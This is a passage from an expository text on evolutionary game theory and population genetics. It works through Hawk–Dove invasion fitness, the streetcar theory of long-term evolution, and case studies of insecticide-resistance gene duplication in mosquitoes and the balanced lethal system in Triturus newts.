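In the Hawk–Dove game with V = 2, C = 3 and a baseline fitness of 10, suppose that aa animals play Hawk with probability 0.2, Aa animals with probability 0.3 and AA animals with probability 0.4. Hawk earns more than Dove as long as the population plays Hawk less than two thirds of the time, so AA animals are the fittest and A spreads until every animal is AA. The frequency of Hawk stops at 0.4 because no genotype plays Hawk more often.

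Against these opponents, Hawk earns 2 − 2.5 × 0.4 = 1.0 and Dove earns 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. An animal that plays Hawk with probability x therefore has a fitness of

w(x, 0.4) = 10 + 1.0x + 0.6(1 − x) = 10.6 + 0.4x.

The AA animals have a fitness of 10.76. Suppose a mutation produces a new allele whose carriers play Hawk with an average probability of 0.5. Their fitness is 10.80, so the allele's invasion fitness is λ = 10.80/10.76, or about 1.0037. The allele invades slowly. While it is rare, it takes about 620 generations to become ten times as common.

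The calculation is similar for other populations. Write x̂ for the average probability of playing Hawk in the population and x_μ for the average among the mutants. The mutants' fitness then exceeds the population's mean fitness by

(x_μ − x̂)(1 − 1.5x̂).

The second bracket is Hawk's payoff minus Dove's. It is positive when x̂ is below 2/3 and negative when x̂ is above 2/3. Mutants that fight more than average can therefore invade a population below the ESS, and mutants that fight less than average can invade one above it.

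### The growth of a mutant lineage

The average x_μ is easy to find if every carrier of the new allele behaves the same way. Carriers usually differ because they have different alleles at other loci. Eshel and Feldman's result covers a trait affected by two loci, each with any number of alleles, and any interaction between them. Van Cleve sets out the derivation, which starts with an internally stable population in which a new allele, μ, appears at one of the loci.

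1. While μ is rare, its carriers almost always mate with animals that lack it. Nearly every carrier therefore has one chromosome with μ and one ordinary chromosome.
2. A carrier's trait depends on μ, on the allele next to μ at the other locus, and on the alleles on the ordinary chromosome. Carriers with different combinations may have different numbers of offspring.
3. In the first generations, the mix of combinations changes. Copies of μ in favourable combinations multiply faster, while recombination moves copies from one combination to another. The mix then settles into fixed proportions, although the total number of copies keeps growing or shrinking.
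4. The average trait of the carriers in this settled mix is x_μ.
5. In a game like Hawk–Dove, fitness is a linear function of the probability of playing Hawk. The average fitness of the carriers is therefore equal to the fitness of one animal with the average trait, w(x_μ, x̂). For the same reason, the mean fitness of the population is w(x̂, x̂).
6. A carrier passes μ to half its offspring on average, as it would any other allele. The frequency of μ is therefore multiplied each generation by

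λ = w(x_μ, x̂)/w(x̂, x̂).

The full expression for the average in step 4 is

x_μ = Σ u_j p̂_kl x_μjkl,

where u_j is the share of μ copies that are next to allele j at the other locus, p̂_kl is the frequency of the ordinary chromosome with alleles k and l, and x_μjkl is the trait of an animal with that combination. Mathematically, the shares u_j are an eigenvector of the matrix that turns one generation of mutant chromosomes into the next, and λ is the corresponding eigenvalue.

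The mutant invades if w(x_μ, x̂) is greater than w(x̂, x̂). This is the comparison in the first condition of the ESS definition, with the average trait of a mutant lineage in place of the alternative strategy. According to Van Cleve, W. D. Hamilton had already used the idea in his work on the sex ratio, calling a ratio "unbeatable" if no alternative could invade it.

### The effect of recombination

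Recombination can change which allele is next to μ, but it doesn't create or destroy copies of μ, so the recombination rate, r, does not appear in the formula for λ. But r does affect the mix of combinations, and therefore x_μ.

A second population that stops at 0.4 shows how large this effect can be. Suppose that BB and bb animals play Hawk with probability 0.2 and Bb animals with probability 0.6. Heterozygotes are the fittest, so B and b each settle at a frequency of one half, and the average probability of playing Hawk is 0.4. A mutation at another locus then produces an allele μ, whose carriers play Hawk with probability 0.7 if they are BB, 0.3 if Bb and 0.1 if bb. When μ is next to B, half of its carriers are BB and half are Bb, so their average is 0.5. When μ is next to b, half are Bb and half are bb, so their average is 0.2.

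| Recombination rate | Copies of μ next to B | x_μ | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51% | 0.352 | 0.998 |
| 1% | 72% | 0.417 | 1.0006 |
| 0.1% | 96% | 0.487 | 1.003 |

When recombination is rare, most copies of μ end up next to B, where they do best, but frequent recombination spreads them almost evenly between B and b. The allele μ can invade only if the recombination rate r is below about 1.5%, so nobody could predict its fate without knowing the genetics.

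An endpoint, however, must resist every possible mutation. Suppose another mutation makes all its carriers play Hawk more than 40% of the time, whatever their other alleles are. Its x_μ is an average of numbers above 0.4, so it exceeds 0.4 and the mutation invades at every recombination rate. A population at 0.4 therefore cannot be at an endpoint if such a mutation is possible.

The result covers traits that affect fitness directly, in a large, randomly mating population and a constant environment. Van Cleve describes a model outside these conditions, in which the endpoint depends on the recombination rate, r. The environment alternates every 50 generations, and the evolving trait is the mutation rate at another locus. Without recombination between that locus and the one that controls its mutation rate, the mutation rate that resists invasion is about one mutation in 50 generations. That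 rate falls as recombination increases and then drops abruptly to zero. An allele that raises the mutation rate benefits only if it stays with the useful mutations it has caused, and recombination separates them.

### The theorem for two loci

Van Cleve gives the theorem for large, randomly mating diploid populations in which two loci affect the trait:

- If an equilibrium is externally stable, its average trait is an ESS.
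- If an internally stable equilibrium has an ESS as its average trait, it is externally stable.

Together these statements correspond to premise 2 of the argument for ignoring genetics.

Whether every externally stable equilibrium is at an ESS depends on which mutations are possible, as does the terminal stop. Without mutations that increase fighting, the AA population would stay at 0.4. Hammerstein (1996), in *Darwinian adaptation, population genetics and the streetcar theory of evolution*, therefore requires a sufficiently wide range of potential mutant alleles. The converse claim doesn't need this requirement, because a population that can resist every imaginable mutation can also resist any subset of them.

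The converse does require the equilibrium to be internally stable, because a population can have the same average strategy as the ESS without being at an equilibrium. Suppose that in a haploid species, AB and ab animals play Hawk, Ab and aB animals play Dove, and the ESS is two thirds Hawks. If a third of the population is AB, a third is ab, and a sixth each are Ab and aB, then Hawks and Doves have the same fitness and selection changes nothing. But if the animals mate at random and recombination is free, only 58% of the next generation are Hawks, so the population leaves the ESS without any new mutation.

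The theorem also implies that when the fitness of traits does not depend on what others do, every animal must have the best trait at an endpoint, provided mutation can produce an allele that gives all its carriers that trait. This is the stronger of the two claims that Birch distinguished. It holds because whenever some animals lack the best trait, mean fitness is below that of the best trait, so such an allele has a λ above 1, as N did in the A/S population.

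### Why a mixed ESS needs the tie-break

In a population at the Hawk–Dove ESS, every mutant has the same fitness as everyone else, so λ is exactly 1. The same is true of every mixed ESS in a game of this kind. If one of the two behaviours gave higher fitness, an animal could do better by always using it, and the mixture would not be an ESS.

The formula for λ leaves out the mutants' effect on the average opponent, so whether they spread depends on the second ESS condition, the tie-break.

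Suppose that 1% of the animals are mutants that always play Hawk and the rest play Hawk two thirds of the time. The average frequency of Hawk is then 0.67, so Hawk earns 0.005 less than Dove. Because the mutants play Hawk with probability 1 instead of 2/3, their fitness is about 0.0017, or 0.016%, lower than that of the others. If they make up 10% of the population, their disadvantage is ten times as large. Mutants that always play Dove are also at a disadvantage, because they make Hawk the better strategy.

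In the Nobel seminar that Kuhn and colleagues published, Selten and Hammerstein explain that a mutant that merely ties with the established strategy could spread by genetic drift (chance changes in frequency). The second condition is meant to exclude this. But a mutant at 1% has a disadvantage of only 0.016%, which chance can outweigh in many real populations. A mixed ESS therefore keeps the population's average near 2/3 but does little to remove individual mutants while they are rare.

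Selection has even less effect on which genotypes produce the average. If always-Hawk and always-Dove alleles enter a haploid population in a ratio of two to one, the average probability of playing Hawk stays at 2/3 and selection acts against neither allele. They could replace the mixed strategy by chance, leaving a polymorphic population that fights as often as before. This is a good reason to define the terminal stop by behaviour, as Selten and Hammerstein do. If all genetic change had to stop as well, no mixed ESS could count as an endpoint.

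### Nash equilibria and evolutionarily stable strategies

Selten and Hammerstein's two theorems differ slightly from the version in Van Cleve. They use the Nash equilibrium, which John Nash introduced for games between people. In a game like Hawk–Dove, a strategy x̂ is a Nash equilibrium if no alternative does better against x̂ than x̂ itself does, so that w(x̂, x̂) ≥ w(y, x̂) for every y. An ESS is a Nash equilibrium that meets one more condition. If an alternative ties with it, the ESS must do better against that alternative than the alternative does against itself. Maynard Smith and Price did not at first know that the ESS was related to Nash's idea.

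The theorems are:

- only a Nash equilibrium can be phenotypically stable, which is their term for the state of a population at a terminal stop
- a monomorphic population can be at a terminal stop if and only if its strategy is an ESS.

The first theorem follows largely from the formula for λ. If the population is not at a Nash equilibrium, some behaviour earns more than the average. An allele that makes all its carriers use that behaviour has a λ above 1. This reasoning holds for any number of behaviours and any recombination rate.

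But not every Nash equilibrium is stable. Suppose animals meet on a narrow path and each gains 1 if both keep to the same side. If everyone chooses a side at random, an animal gains 0.5 on average whatever it does, so choosing at random is a Nash equilibrium. A mutant that always keeps left also gains 0.5 on average from meeting the others, but it gains 1 from meeting another mutant. Its λ is 1 while it is very rare, and its advantage grows as it becomes more common. Choosing at random is therefore not an ESS, and the population won't stay there.

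This example also shows why the theorem in Van Cleve can refer to an ESS without requiring a monomorphic population. The theorem covers only two behaviours, so a single number describes what the population does. At a Nash equilibrium that is not an ESS, a mutant gains an advantage by moving this number away from the equilibrium, as the left-keeping mutant did. The exception is games in which both behaviours always earn the same, where selection has nothing to act on. With three or more behaviours, a polymorphic population can change in several directions at once, and being at a Nash equilibrium no longer determines whether it is stable.

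According to Weissing's summary of the two theorems, only populations at local fitness optima, or Nash strategies, can be stable in the long term, and a monomorphic population is stable if and only if its strategy is an ESS. If mutations change a trait such as body size only slightly, a population at a local optimum can resist all of them even though a very different size would be better. The distinction between local and global optima disappears in the Hawk–Dove game because fitness changes linearly with the probability of playing Hawk. If a large change in that probability would help, a small change in the same direction would help too.

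In all three versions, the population stuck at 0.4 is not at a Nash equilibrium, so it cannot be at an endpoint if mutations that increase fighting are possible. In all three, 2/3 can be an endpoint. For a polymorphic population with many behaviours, Selten and Hammerstein's theorems give only a necessary condition for an endpoint, which is that the population must be at a Nash equilibrium. Selten and Hammerstein acknowledge that this is a real restriction, since polymorphism is common in nature.

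### More than two loci

Fighting probably depends on more than two loci, and the calculation of λ extends easily to that case. Each copy of μ can now occur with more combinations of other alleles, but the mix of combinations still settles, recombination still leaves the number of copies of μ unchanged, and x_μ is still an average over the carriers. In *External stability and ESS* (1988), Liberman worked out when a new allele will increase in such systems.

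Van Cleve says only that Liberman's work "probably extends" the theorem to any finite number of loci. Some caution is sensible, particularly about a mixed ESS, where λ is 1 and so a proof has to follow the mutant after it stops being rare. By then some animals carry two copies of it, and the frequencies at all the other loci may be changing.

Hammerstein developed the streetcar theory for any number of loci and allowed for epistasis. He used the same models that geneticists had used to show how badly selection can fail to improve a trait. Moran's result that mean fitness can fall in short-term evolution remains true in these models, and so does the theorem about the endpoints of long-term evolution.

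### The six assumptions

Van Cleve lists six assumptions behind the two-locus theorem and its extensions:

1. The trait is the probability of choosing between two behaviours.
2. Fitness is a linear function of the trait.
3. Individuals interact in pairs that form at random.
4. The population is large enough for chance, including genetic drift, to be ignored.
5. Mutations are rare enough for each one to reach a short-term equilibrium before the next arrives.
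6. Two or more haploid or diploid loci determine the trait.

Weissing argued that the two results about endpoints also hold when fitness depends non-linearly on the rest of the population, when many loci affect the trait, and under quite general mating systems. This removes the second assumption and confirms that the sixth can cover many loci. It also removes the theorem's unlisted assumption of random mating.

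The linear assumption lets the mutants' average trait stand in for their average fitness. This substitution fails for a trait such as body length. If half the carriers of a mutant allele are a centimetre too long and half are a centimetre too short, their average length is ideal, but none of them is as fit as an animal of the ideal length. For such traits, the correct test is whether the carriers' average fitness exceeds the population's mean fitness.

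In a monomorphic population, this test gives the same answer about endpoints. Suppose everyone has a trait that does strictly better than any alternative when nearly everyone has it. A new allele that changes the trait then lowers the fitness of every carrier, whatever their other alleles are, and so lowers the carriers' average fitness. If some alternative does better, an allele that produces it in all its carriers will spread. The argument holds for any fitness function and any number of loci, provided that carriers pass on the new allele as often as they pass on any other.

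Polymorphic populations are harder to analyze because they have no single resident trait to compare each carrier with. Weissing saw little hope of finding a game-theoretic criterion for their stability. His extensions therefore help most with traits that vary little within a species.

Of the other assumptions, limiting the trait to two behaviours is more restrictive than requiring random pairs. According to Van Cleve, random pairs are unnecessary if fitness is linear, because the result for a larger group can then be written as a combination of results for pairs. For three or more behaviours, Cressman, Hofbauer and Hines (1996), in *Evolutionary stability in strategic models of single-locus frequency-dependent viability selection*, proved that an ESS is stable if there are at most three alleles at a single locus, and left the general case open.

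In a small population, even an allele with a λ above 1 can die out by chance, and a slightly harmful one can take over. Theorists therefore replace λ with the probability that a single mutant allele eventually takes over. In a haploid population of N individuals, this probability is 1/N for an allele that has no effect on fitness. For an allele that changes the trait from z to z + δ, where δ is small, Van Cleve (2020), in *Building a synthetic basis for kin selection and evolutionary game theory*, gives the approximation

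1/N + δS(z).

S(z) measures how selection acts on small increases in the trait. If it is positive, mutants with slightly more of the trait take over more often than they would by chance. If it is negative, mutants with slightly less of the trait have that advantage. The candidates for an ESS are the values of z at which S(z) is zero. The assumption of a large population therefore seems fairly easy to relax, at least for mutations with small effects.

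The assumption that mutations arrive one at a time is harder to give up. Each step in the theory starts from a population at equilibrium, and λ describes a single rare allele entering it. If several new alleles are spreading at once, each one changes the population that the others are entering. Van Cleve notes that the usual mathematical tools of evolutionary theory cannot handle this case.

### Endpoints and routes

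None of these results shows that a population will reach an ESS. Van Cleve writes that long-term evolution eventually leads to an externally stable equilibrium, but that claim is about the whole sequence of mutations, and the theorem applies to only one equilibrium at a time.

Suppose that in the AA population at 0.4, animals with one copy of the new allele play Hawk with probability 0.5, but animals with two copies do so with probability only 0.2. The allele's λ is still 1.0037, because nearly all its carriers have one copy while it is rare. As it spreads, animals with two copies become more common, and it stops at a frequency of 25%, where the population's average probability of playing Hawk is 0.425. As the theorem implies, the population did not stay at 0.4, but the invasion moved it less than a tenth of the way to 2/3.

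A mutation that makes all its carriers fight more could move the population on from 0.425. But the theorem doesn't prevent the moves from becoming so small that they never add up to the remaining distance. Also, a trait that can resist mutants isn't necessarily one that nearby populations will evolve towards, which is a separate property called convergence stability.

Weissing considered these gaps important. He pointed out that many interesting systems have no equilibrium that is stable in the long term, and that even where one exists, it is unclear whether a population can reach it by replacing one gene at a time.

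## Whether the necessary mutations arrive

The theorem about endpoints requires mutation to produce a wide enough range of alleles, but rarely enough that allele frequencies settle after each new allele before the next arrives. These requirements conflict because the more useful alleles mutation can produce, the more often one of them will start to spread.

### The wait and the spread

McCandlish and Stoltzfus (2014), in *Modeling Evolution Using the Probability of Fixation*, review a simple way to calculate how long a population waits for a useful allele. A population of N diploid animals has 2N copies of each locus. If each copy mutates to the needed allele with probability u per generation, 2Nu new copies of that allele arise each generation. Most of them disappear by chance while they are still rare. If one copy gives an animal an advantage of s and two copies give it 2s, a new copy has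 a chance of only about 2s of taking over the population. Successful copies therefore arise at a rate of

2Nu × 2s = 4Nus

per generation, and the average wait is 1/(4Nus) generations.

The allele then has to spread. Each generation, the ratio of new copies to old ones grows by a factor of about 1 + s. It has to rise from about 1/(2N), when there is one new copy, to about 2N, when one old copy remains. This takes about (2/s) ln(2N) generations.

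Suppose that u is 10⁻⁸ and s is 0.01:

| | 100,000 animals | 10 million animals |
|---|---|---|
| New copies per generation | 0.002 | 0.2 |
| Chance that a new copy takes over | 2% | 2% |
| Average wait for a successful copy | 25,000 generations | 250 generations |
| Time to spread | 2,400 generations | 3,400 generations |

The allele's spread takes about a tenth as long as the wait for it in the smaller population, and about 13 times as long in the larger one. If a second locus in the larger population can supply a different useful allele at the same rate, that allele will probably start to spread long before the first one has finished.

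The smaller population avoids this only if few useful alleles are possible. If mutations at ten loci could each produce a useful allele, a successful copy would arise every 2,500 generations on average, about as long as each allele takes to spread.

Stronger selection does not shorten the wait for a successful mutation relative to the time the allele then takes to spread. Doubling s halves the time to spread, but it also doubles the chance that a new copy takes over, which halves the wait. The ratio of spread time to waiting time is 8Nu ln(2N), which does not depend on s.

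### How rare mutations have to be

Nicolas Champagnat proved an exact version of the rarity condition in 2006, for a model in which asexual individuals are born, compete, mutate and die. Write K for the scale of the population's size and u for the probability that a newborn is a mutant. As K grows, the population's history approaches a sequence of single replacements if, for every positive constant V,

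e^(−VK) ≪ u ≪ 1/(K ln K),

where ≪ means that the ratio of the left side to the right side shrinks to zero. The upper limit keeps invasions from overlapping, and it has the same form as the ratio above. The lower limit is there because any finite population eventually dies out by chance. This takes a time that grows exponentially with its size, and the next mutation has to come sooner. Pierre Collet, Sylvie Méléard and Hans Metz later proved a corresponding result for diploids with Mendelian inheritance, for a trait that depends on one locus.

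In these theorems, u covers every mutation that affects the trait, useful or not. The product uK ln K should be far below 1. With u at 10⁻⁸, it is about 0.01 for a population of 100,000 and 1.6 for one of 10 million. If a thousand different mutations can affect how an animal fights, u rises to 10⁻⁵, and the product is about 12 even for the smaller population.

McCandlish and Stoltzfus give a stricter rule of thumb, 8N²u ≪ 1. It allows time for neutral alleles, which don't affect fitness, to replace the old allele. This takes about 4N generations if it happens at all. With u at 10⁻⁸, only populations well below 3,500 animals meet the condition. The rule seems too strict for predicting behaviour, since a biologist doesn't care whether neutral alleles are still drifting. But with epistasis, an allele that is neutral now can change the effect of the next mutation, so ignoring neutral alleles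 isn't always safe.

### Several alleles at once

Many populations, then, probably violate the assumption that mutations arrive one at a time. How much this matters depends partly on whether the loci interact (epistasis). McCandlish and Stoltzfus describe models in which any number of alleles can spread together if the loci recombine freely, there is no epistasis and selection is weak. But the streetcar theory is meant to cover epistasis as well, so these models justify only part of it.

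Overlap between mutations also matters less at the endpoint than on the way there. If everyone has the same strategy and every alternative does strictly worse against it, ten different rare mutants will decline just as one would, because they hardly ever meet each other. A population that fights too little can still be invaded by a mutation that makes all its carriers fight more, even while other alleles are spreading. The theory's description of possible endpoints therefore seems fairly robust. Its picture of the route as a series of stops seems less so, because a large population may rarely be at equilibrium.

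McCandlish and Stoltzfus describe how well models with one mutation at a time fit natural populations as a major unsolved question. Fisher, Wright and J. B. S. Haldane, who founded mathematical population genetics, thought that selection mostly works on alleles that are already present. If so, animals often adapt without waiting for new mutations. This helps biologists who want to predict the animals' behaviour, but the streetcar theory doesn't cover such cases.

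### Which traits mutation can produce

Hammerstein's assumption of a "sufficiently wide range" of mutant alleles is partly an assumption about development, the process by which an animal grows its body and brain. A mutation could make a stickleback fight only when it reached the territory first, but the fish's brain must already be able to register who came first. A single change in DNA is unlikely to produce both that ability and the rule about when to fight.

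The Hawk–Dove population stuck at 0.4 needs only a mutation that makes all its carriers fight a little more, since any such mutation will invade. These mutations are probably common. *Demographic and Genetic Constraints on Evolution* (Gomulkiewicz and Houle, 2009) notes that few large studies have failed to find genetic variation in an individual trait.

They think variation is more likely to be missing for particular combinations of traits, such as higher fertility together with better survival. One reason is pleiotropy, in which a single allele affects several traits. In the population at 0.4, an allele whose carriers play Hawk half the time raised their fitness from 10.76 to 10.80. Suppose the allele also makes males attack females that come to mate, which lowers the carriers' fitness by 0.05. Their fitness is then 10.75, so the allele disappears. If every mutation that increases fighting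 has this side effect, the population stays at 0.4.

Van Cleve warns that such links can strongly affect where long-term evolution leads, even with only two traits. A biologist can sometimes allow for them without identifying any genes, by treating fighting and courtship as one strategy and subtracting the lost fitness, which would correct the prediction to 0.4. But the biologist must know that no mutation can separate the two traits, which is a fact about genetics and development. If one mutation in a thousand affects fighting alone, the population will eventually move away from 0.4, though this may take a thousand times longer.

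Some populations do not have that long. Gomulkiewicz and Houle distinguish absolute constraints, where useful genetic variation is absent, from quantitative ones, where there is only a little. In theory, time overcomes a quantitative constraint, but a population whose environment has changed may die out first, which makes the constraint absolute in practice. A population of 100,000 that shrinks by 10% each generation is gone after about 110 generations, too soon for a mutation that takes 25,000 generations on average to arrive. This danger is much smaller for a population that only fights less than the ESS predicts, since it need not be shrinking.

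### Mutation bias

Even if mutation can produce every relevant allele, it produces some much more often than others. *Understanding bias in the introduction of variation as an evolutionary cause* (Stoltzfus, 2018) compares evolution to a blind robot climbing a mountain. The robot reaches for a nearby hold at random and is more likely to move if the hold is higher. If its left arm is more active, it climbs up and to the left. On a smooth hill it reaches the same summit anyway, but on rough ground it tends to end up on a peak to the left of where it started.

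The size of the effect follows from the formula for the wait. If two beneficial alleles are possible, the odds that the population acquires allele 1 before allele 2 are

(u₁/u₂) × (s₁/s₂).

Doubling an allele's mutation rate therefore helps it exactly as much as doubling its selective advantage. Stoltzfus tested this in simulations where one allele had an advantage of 0.02 and the other 0.01. When mutation produced the weaker allele 16 times as often, populations of 1,000 evolved it about eight times as often as the stronger one. Stronger selection did not reduce the effect of this mutation bias.

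The effect nearly vanished when both alleles were present at the start, even at a frequency of 0.5%. Selection then acted on both at once and almost always established the better one. Mutation bias therefore matters most when useful mutations are rare, as the streetcar theory assumes. In populations that fit this assumption well, biologists have the most reason to ask which mutations arise most often.

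Stoltzfus cites some experimental evidence for the effect. Cunningham and colleagues let a virus adapt in the presence of a chemical that mostly causes one type of mutation. Mutations that cut a protein short evolved 11 times, and all 11 were of that type. This is only suggestive, because some types of mutation are more likely than others to create the DNA sequences that end a protein.

The Hawk–Dove game has only one ESS, so mutation bias affects only how a population reaches it and which genes are involved. Bias matters more in games with several ESSs. For example, animals that meet on a narrow path can all keep left or all keep right, and both conventions are evolutionarily stable. If mutations for keeping left are four times as common as equally effective ones for keeping right, and successful mutations are rare, about four in five populations that start by choosing sides at random will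 end up keeping left. The theory correctly predicts that each population will settle on a convention, but someone who knows nothing about mutation cannot say which is more likely.

### Mosquitoes that keep both alleles

The allele N, which removed the obstacle in the A/S population, was an invention. Mosquitoes have evolved a real solution to the same problem.

Two common types of insecticide block acetylcholinesterase, an enzyme that nerves need and that mosquitoes make from a gene called *ace-1*. *Ace-1 duplication in Anopheles gambiae* describes how changing one amino acid in the enzyme makes a mosquito resistant. The change probably also makes the enzyme much less active, which harms the mosquito when there is no insecticide. According to *An ace-1 gene duplication resorbs the fitness cost associated with resistance*, a mosquito that moves between treated and untreated areas may therefore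 do best with one resistant and one susceptible copy of the gene. Like AS animals, however, these heterozygotes cannot pass the combination on to all their offspring.

Duplication of the gene removes this difficulty by putting a resistant and a susceptible copy on the same chromosome. A mosquito with two such chromosomes passes on both versions in every egg or sperm. *Insecticide resistance to organophosphates in Culex pipiens complex from Lebanon* calls these insects "permanent heterozygotes". In a small sample of *Culex pipiens* mosquitoes from Beirut in 2005, 12.1% had three versions of the enzyme, which requires more than two copies of the gene. Another 41.4% had both the resistant and the susceptible version, and none had only the susceptible one.

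Mixed duplications have also evolved in mosquitoes that spread malaria. *Contemporary evolution of resistance at the major insecticide target site gene Ace-1* reports that in southern Côte d'Ivoire nearly all *Anopheles coluzzii* carry both versions, and that extra copies of the gene are common there. When a single-copy gene has two alleles, random mating makes at most half of newborns heterozygous. Duplication is therefore a likely explanation for why nearly all the mosquitoes carry both versions, although heavy mortality among homozygotes could contribute.

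*Despite structural identity, ace-1 heterogenous duplication resistance alleles are quite diverse* identifies at least nine different mixed duplications in two populations of the *Anopheles gambiae* group. In all of them, the repeated stretch of DNA is 203,000 base pairs long and begins and ends at the same points, so they may descend from a single duplication whose copies later changed. Whether or not they do, several alleles with a similar effect exist at once, contrary to the assumption of one mutation at a time, and this does not seem to have stopped mosquitoes from evolving the combined trait.

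In the mosquitoes, long-term evolution removed a genetic obstacle within decades of the first heavy use of insecticides. But conditions were favourable, because selection was strong and a fairly ordinary kind of mutation could supply the solution. The new stop may not be the last, since purely resistant alleles should do better than the mixed duplication where people spray heavily.

### Newts that lose half their embryos

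Crested and marbled newts (genus *Triturus*) have a much worse version of the same problem, and they still have it after millions of years. Their largest chromosome comes in two versions, 1A and 1B, and a newt needs one of each to survive, so two healthy parents lose half their embryos on average. Universiteit Leiden's *Triturus newts reveal a genetic balancing act* (2025) dates this arrangement, called a balanced lethal system, to at least 25 million years ago.

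In *Exposing Selection and Genetic Linkage in the Evolutionary Enigmatic Balanced Lethal System*, Meilink, Cvijanović and colleagues (2025) confirmed the pattern by crossing two species whose chromosomes they could tell apart. Among 48 embryos collected before the stage at which many die, 29 had two copies of the same version and 19 had one of each. All 72 embryos that survived this stage had one of each. The researchers found no recombination between the regions that differ.

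In the terms used for the A/S equilibrium, the heterozygote has a fitness of 1, both homozygotes have a fitness of 0, and the mean fitness of newborns is 0.5. An allele that made all its carriers viable would have a λ of 2, a far greater advantage than any in the earlier examples. If there were 100,000 newts with a generation time of five years, and mutation produced such an allele at a rate of 10⁻⁸, the allele would have arisen about 10,000 times in 25 million years, and most of those copies would have escaped early loss. Yet no such mutation has ended the system, and the newts' chromosomes may explain why.

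*Comparative genomics of the balanced lethal system in Triturus newts* (France, 2025) mapped the genomes of *Triturus* and a related genus that lacks the balanced lethal system. The two versions of chromosome 1 in *Triturus*, 1A and 1B, each lack a huge block of genes that the other has. In another related newt, the corresponding blocks are 227 million and 189 million base pairs long. But healthy *Triturus* embryos, which have one of each version, seem to have two copies of the genes in both blocks, because 1A carries two copies of one block and 1B carries two copies of the other. France concludes that the system arose in a single step, when two chromosomes exchanged unequal pieces.

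This structure makes gradual repair nearly impossible. An embryo with two 1A chromosomes lacks one whole block, so restoring a single essential gene would not save it while others are missing. Recombination cannot restore the block either, because 1A has no matching stretch of DNA where the exchange could take place. The mosquitoes' solution was to put both versions on one chromosome, but here that would require a mutation to move about a thousand times as much DNA.

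Even the original, undamaged chromosome might not return. A newt that inherited it together with 1A would have three copies of the genes in one block and only one copy of those in the other, and the reverse with 1B. Many genes work badly in the wrong dose. If these newts have less than half the fitness of healthy ones, the original chromosome has a λ below 1 when rare and disappears, even though a population with only that chromosome would benefit by losing no embryos to the system.

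France tested this explanation in simulations that reduced the survival, fertility and mating success of mixed newts by a quarter each. Together these reductions lower their fitness to about 0.21, which gives the original chromosome a λ of about 0.42. When populations with the old and new chromosomes met, they formed a lasting boundary in 40 of 100 runs. When a single newt at the edge of an expanding population acquired the new chromosomes, the system became established in only two of 10,000 runs.

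The weak point is the size of the penalty, which France chose arbitrarily. Nobody can measure it directly in *Triturus*, because every known species of the genus has the balanced lethal system. *Triturus* can produce viable hybrids with its sister genus, which has an undamaged chromosome 1, so the penalty need not be fatal, but no one knows whether it exceeds one half. The argument that gradual repair is impossible does not depend on this number and seems stronger.

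Another hypothesis is that 1A and 1B descend from two forms of an old Y chromosome. France, Babik and colleagues (2025) found in *Identification of Y-chromosome Turnover in Newts Fails to Support a Sex Chromosome* that neither the Y chromosome of *Triturus* nor that of its sister genus corresponds to chromosome 1. The hypothesis could be true only if newts had replaced their sex chromosomes more often than the data require.

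Berdan, Blanckaert and colleagues (2022), in *Mutation accumulation opposes polymorphism*, simulated how a balanced lethal system could evolve gradually, as two versions of a chromosome that rarely recombine each collect harmful mutations until neither works alone. Usually one version deteriorated faster, which tended to destroy the balance between them. The system evolved only in small populations where the two versions exchanged little DNA. France's evidence for a single large exchange counts against a gradual origin in the newts, though the system may have evolved this way in other species.

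Biologists know of only a handful of balanced lethal systems, including some in fruit flies and evening primroses. The simulations suggest that these systems rarely become established in the first place, so their scarcity is weak evidence that mutation nearly always rescues populations from them. In some lineages of *Triturus* newts, France found a third block of about 130 million base pairs that is present on only one version of the chromosome, and interprets it as a later expansion of the region that cannot recombine.

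## Whether a population can reach the endpoint

Weissing objects that a population may never reach the endpoint even if mutation supplies every allele it needs, because one allele replaces another only if it can spread at the time. Selection does not favor an allele that would become useful only three replacements later. So at every stage, some mutation that leads toward the endpoint must be able to invade.

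### An ESS that repels nearby populations

Suppose that animals hunt in pairs, and that each animal's effort is a number between 0 and 1. An animal with effort y whose partner has effort x has a fitness of

w(y, x) = 10 + 3xy − y².

The term 3xy is the fitness an animal gains from the food, which depends on both efforts, and y² is the fitness it loses through its own effort. In a population that makes no effort, a mutant that makes effort y has a fitness of 10 − y² while everyone else has 10, so zero effort is an ESS.

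Now suppose that everyone has an effort of 0.1, which gives a fitness of 10.02. A mutant with an effort of 0.12 has a fitness of 10.0216 and can invade. A mutant with an effort of 0.08 has a fitness of 10.0176 and cannot. In general, the mutant's advantage is

(y − x)(2x − y),

which is negative whenever y is below x. No mutation that reduces effort can ever spread, however large or small it is. The population evolves towards full effort, which is the game's other ESS, and a population reaches zero effort only if it starts there.

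The missing property is convergence stability, the tendency of nearby populations to evolve towards a trait value. To check for it, theorists use the selection gradient, which is the rate at which a mutant's fitness rises as its trait increases slightly above everyone else's:

D(x) = ∂w(y, x)/∂y, evaluated at y = x.

A trait value x* is convergence stable if D is positive just below it and negative just above it. In the hunting game D(x) = 3x − 2x = x, which is positive whenever the population makes some effort, so zero effort is not convergence stable. In the Hawk–Dove game, mutants that fight more can invade populations below 2/3 and mutants that fight less can invade populations above it, so the ESS is convergence stable.

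Eshel had distinguished the two kinds of stability in 1983, well before the streetcar papers. Martin Nowak published another example in 1990, in *An evolutionarily stable strategy may be inaccessible*. Conversely, a population can evolve towards a trait value that mutants can then invade. This invasion may split the population into two types, a process called evolutionary branching.

For a single trait, this problem gives biologists little reason to study genes. They can calculate D from the same payoffs they used to find the ESS, and discard any ESS that nearby populations would evolve away from.

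### Two traits that evolve together

Genetics matters more when two traits affect each other's evolution. Matessi and Di Pasquale (1996), in *Long-term evolution of multilocus traits*, studied one or two continuous traits that depend on any number of loci. If fitnesses are constant, a monomorphic population at a long-term equilibrium always has maximum fitness. With two traits, however, the measure of fitness depends partly on how closely the loci are linked. They also derived a criterion for whether a population near such an equilibrium will converge on it, and found that mutation can determine whether it does.

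A simple example shows how mutation can do this. Let f be how far a species' level of fighting is above its equilibrium, and g how far its armour is above its own. Suppose the selection gradient is f − 3g for fighting and f − 2g for armour. If the animals fight slightly more than at equilibrium, selection favours even more fighting, but it also favours thicker armour. Thick armour makes attacks less profitable, so selection then favours less fighting.

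How fast armour evolves determines whether this correction comes in time. The population spirals towards the equilibrium if mutations affect both traits equally often and equally strongly, but it spirals away if fighting responds more than twice as fast as armour to the same strength of selection. The payoffs and the equilibrium are the same in both cases, so a biologist who knew only the payoffs could not tell which would happen.

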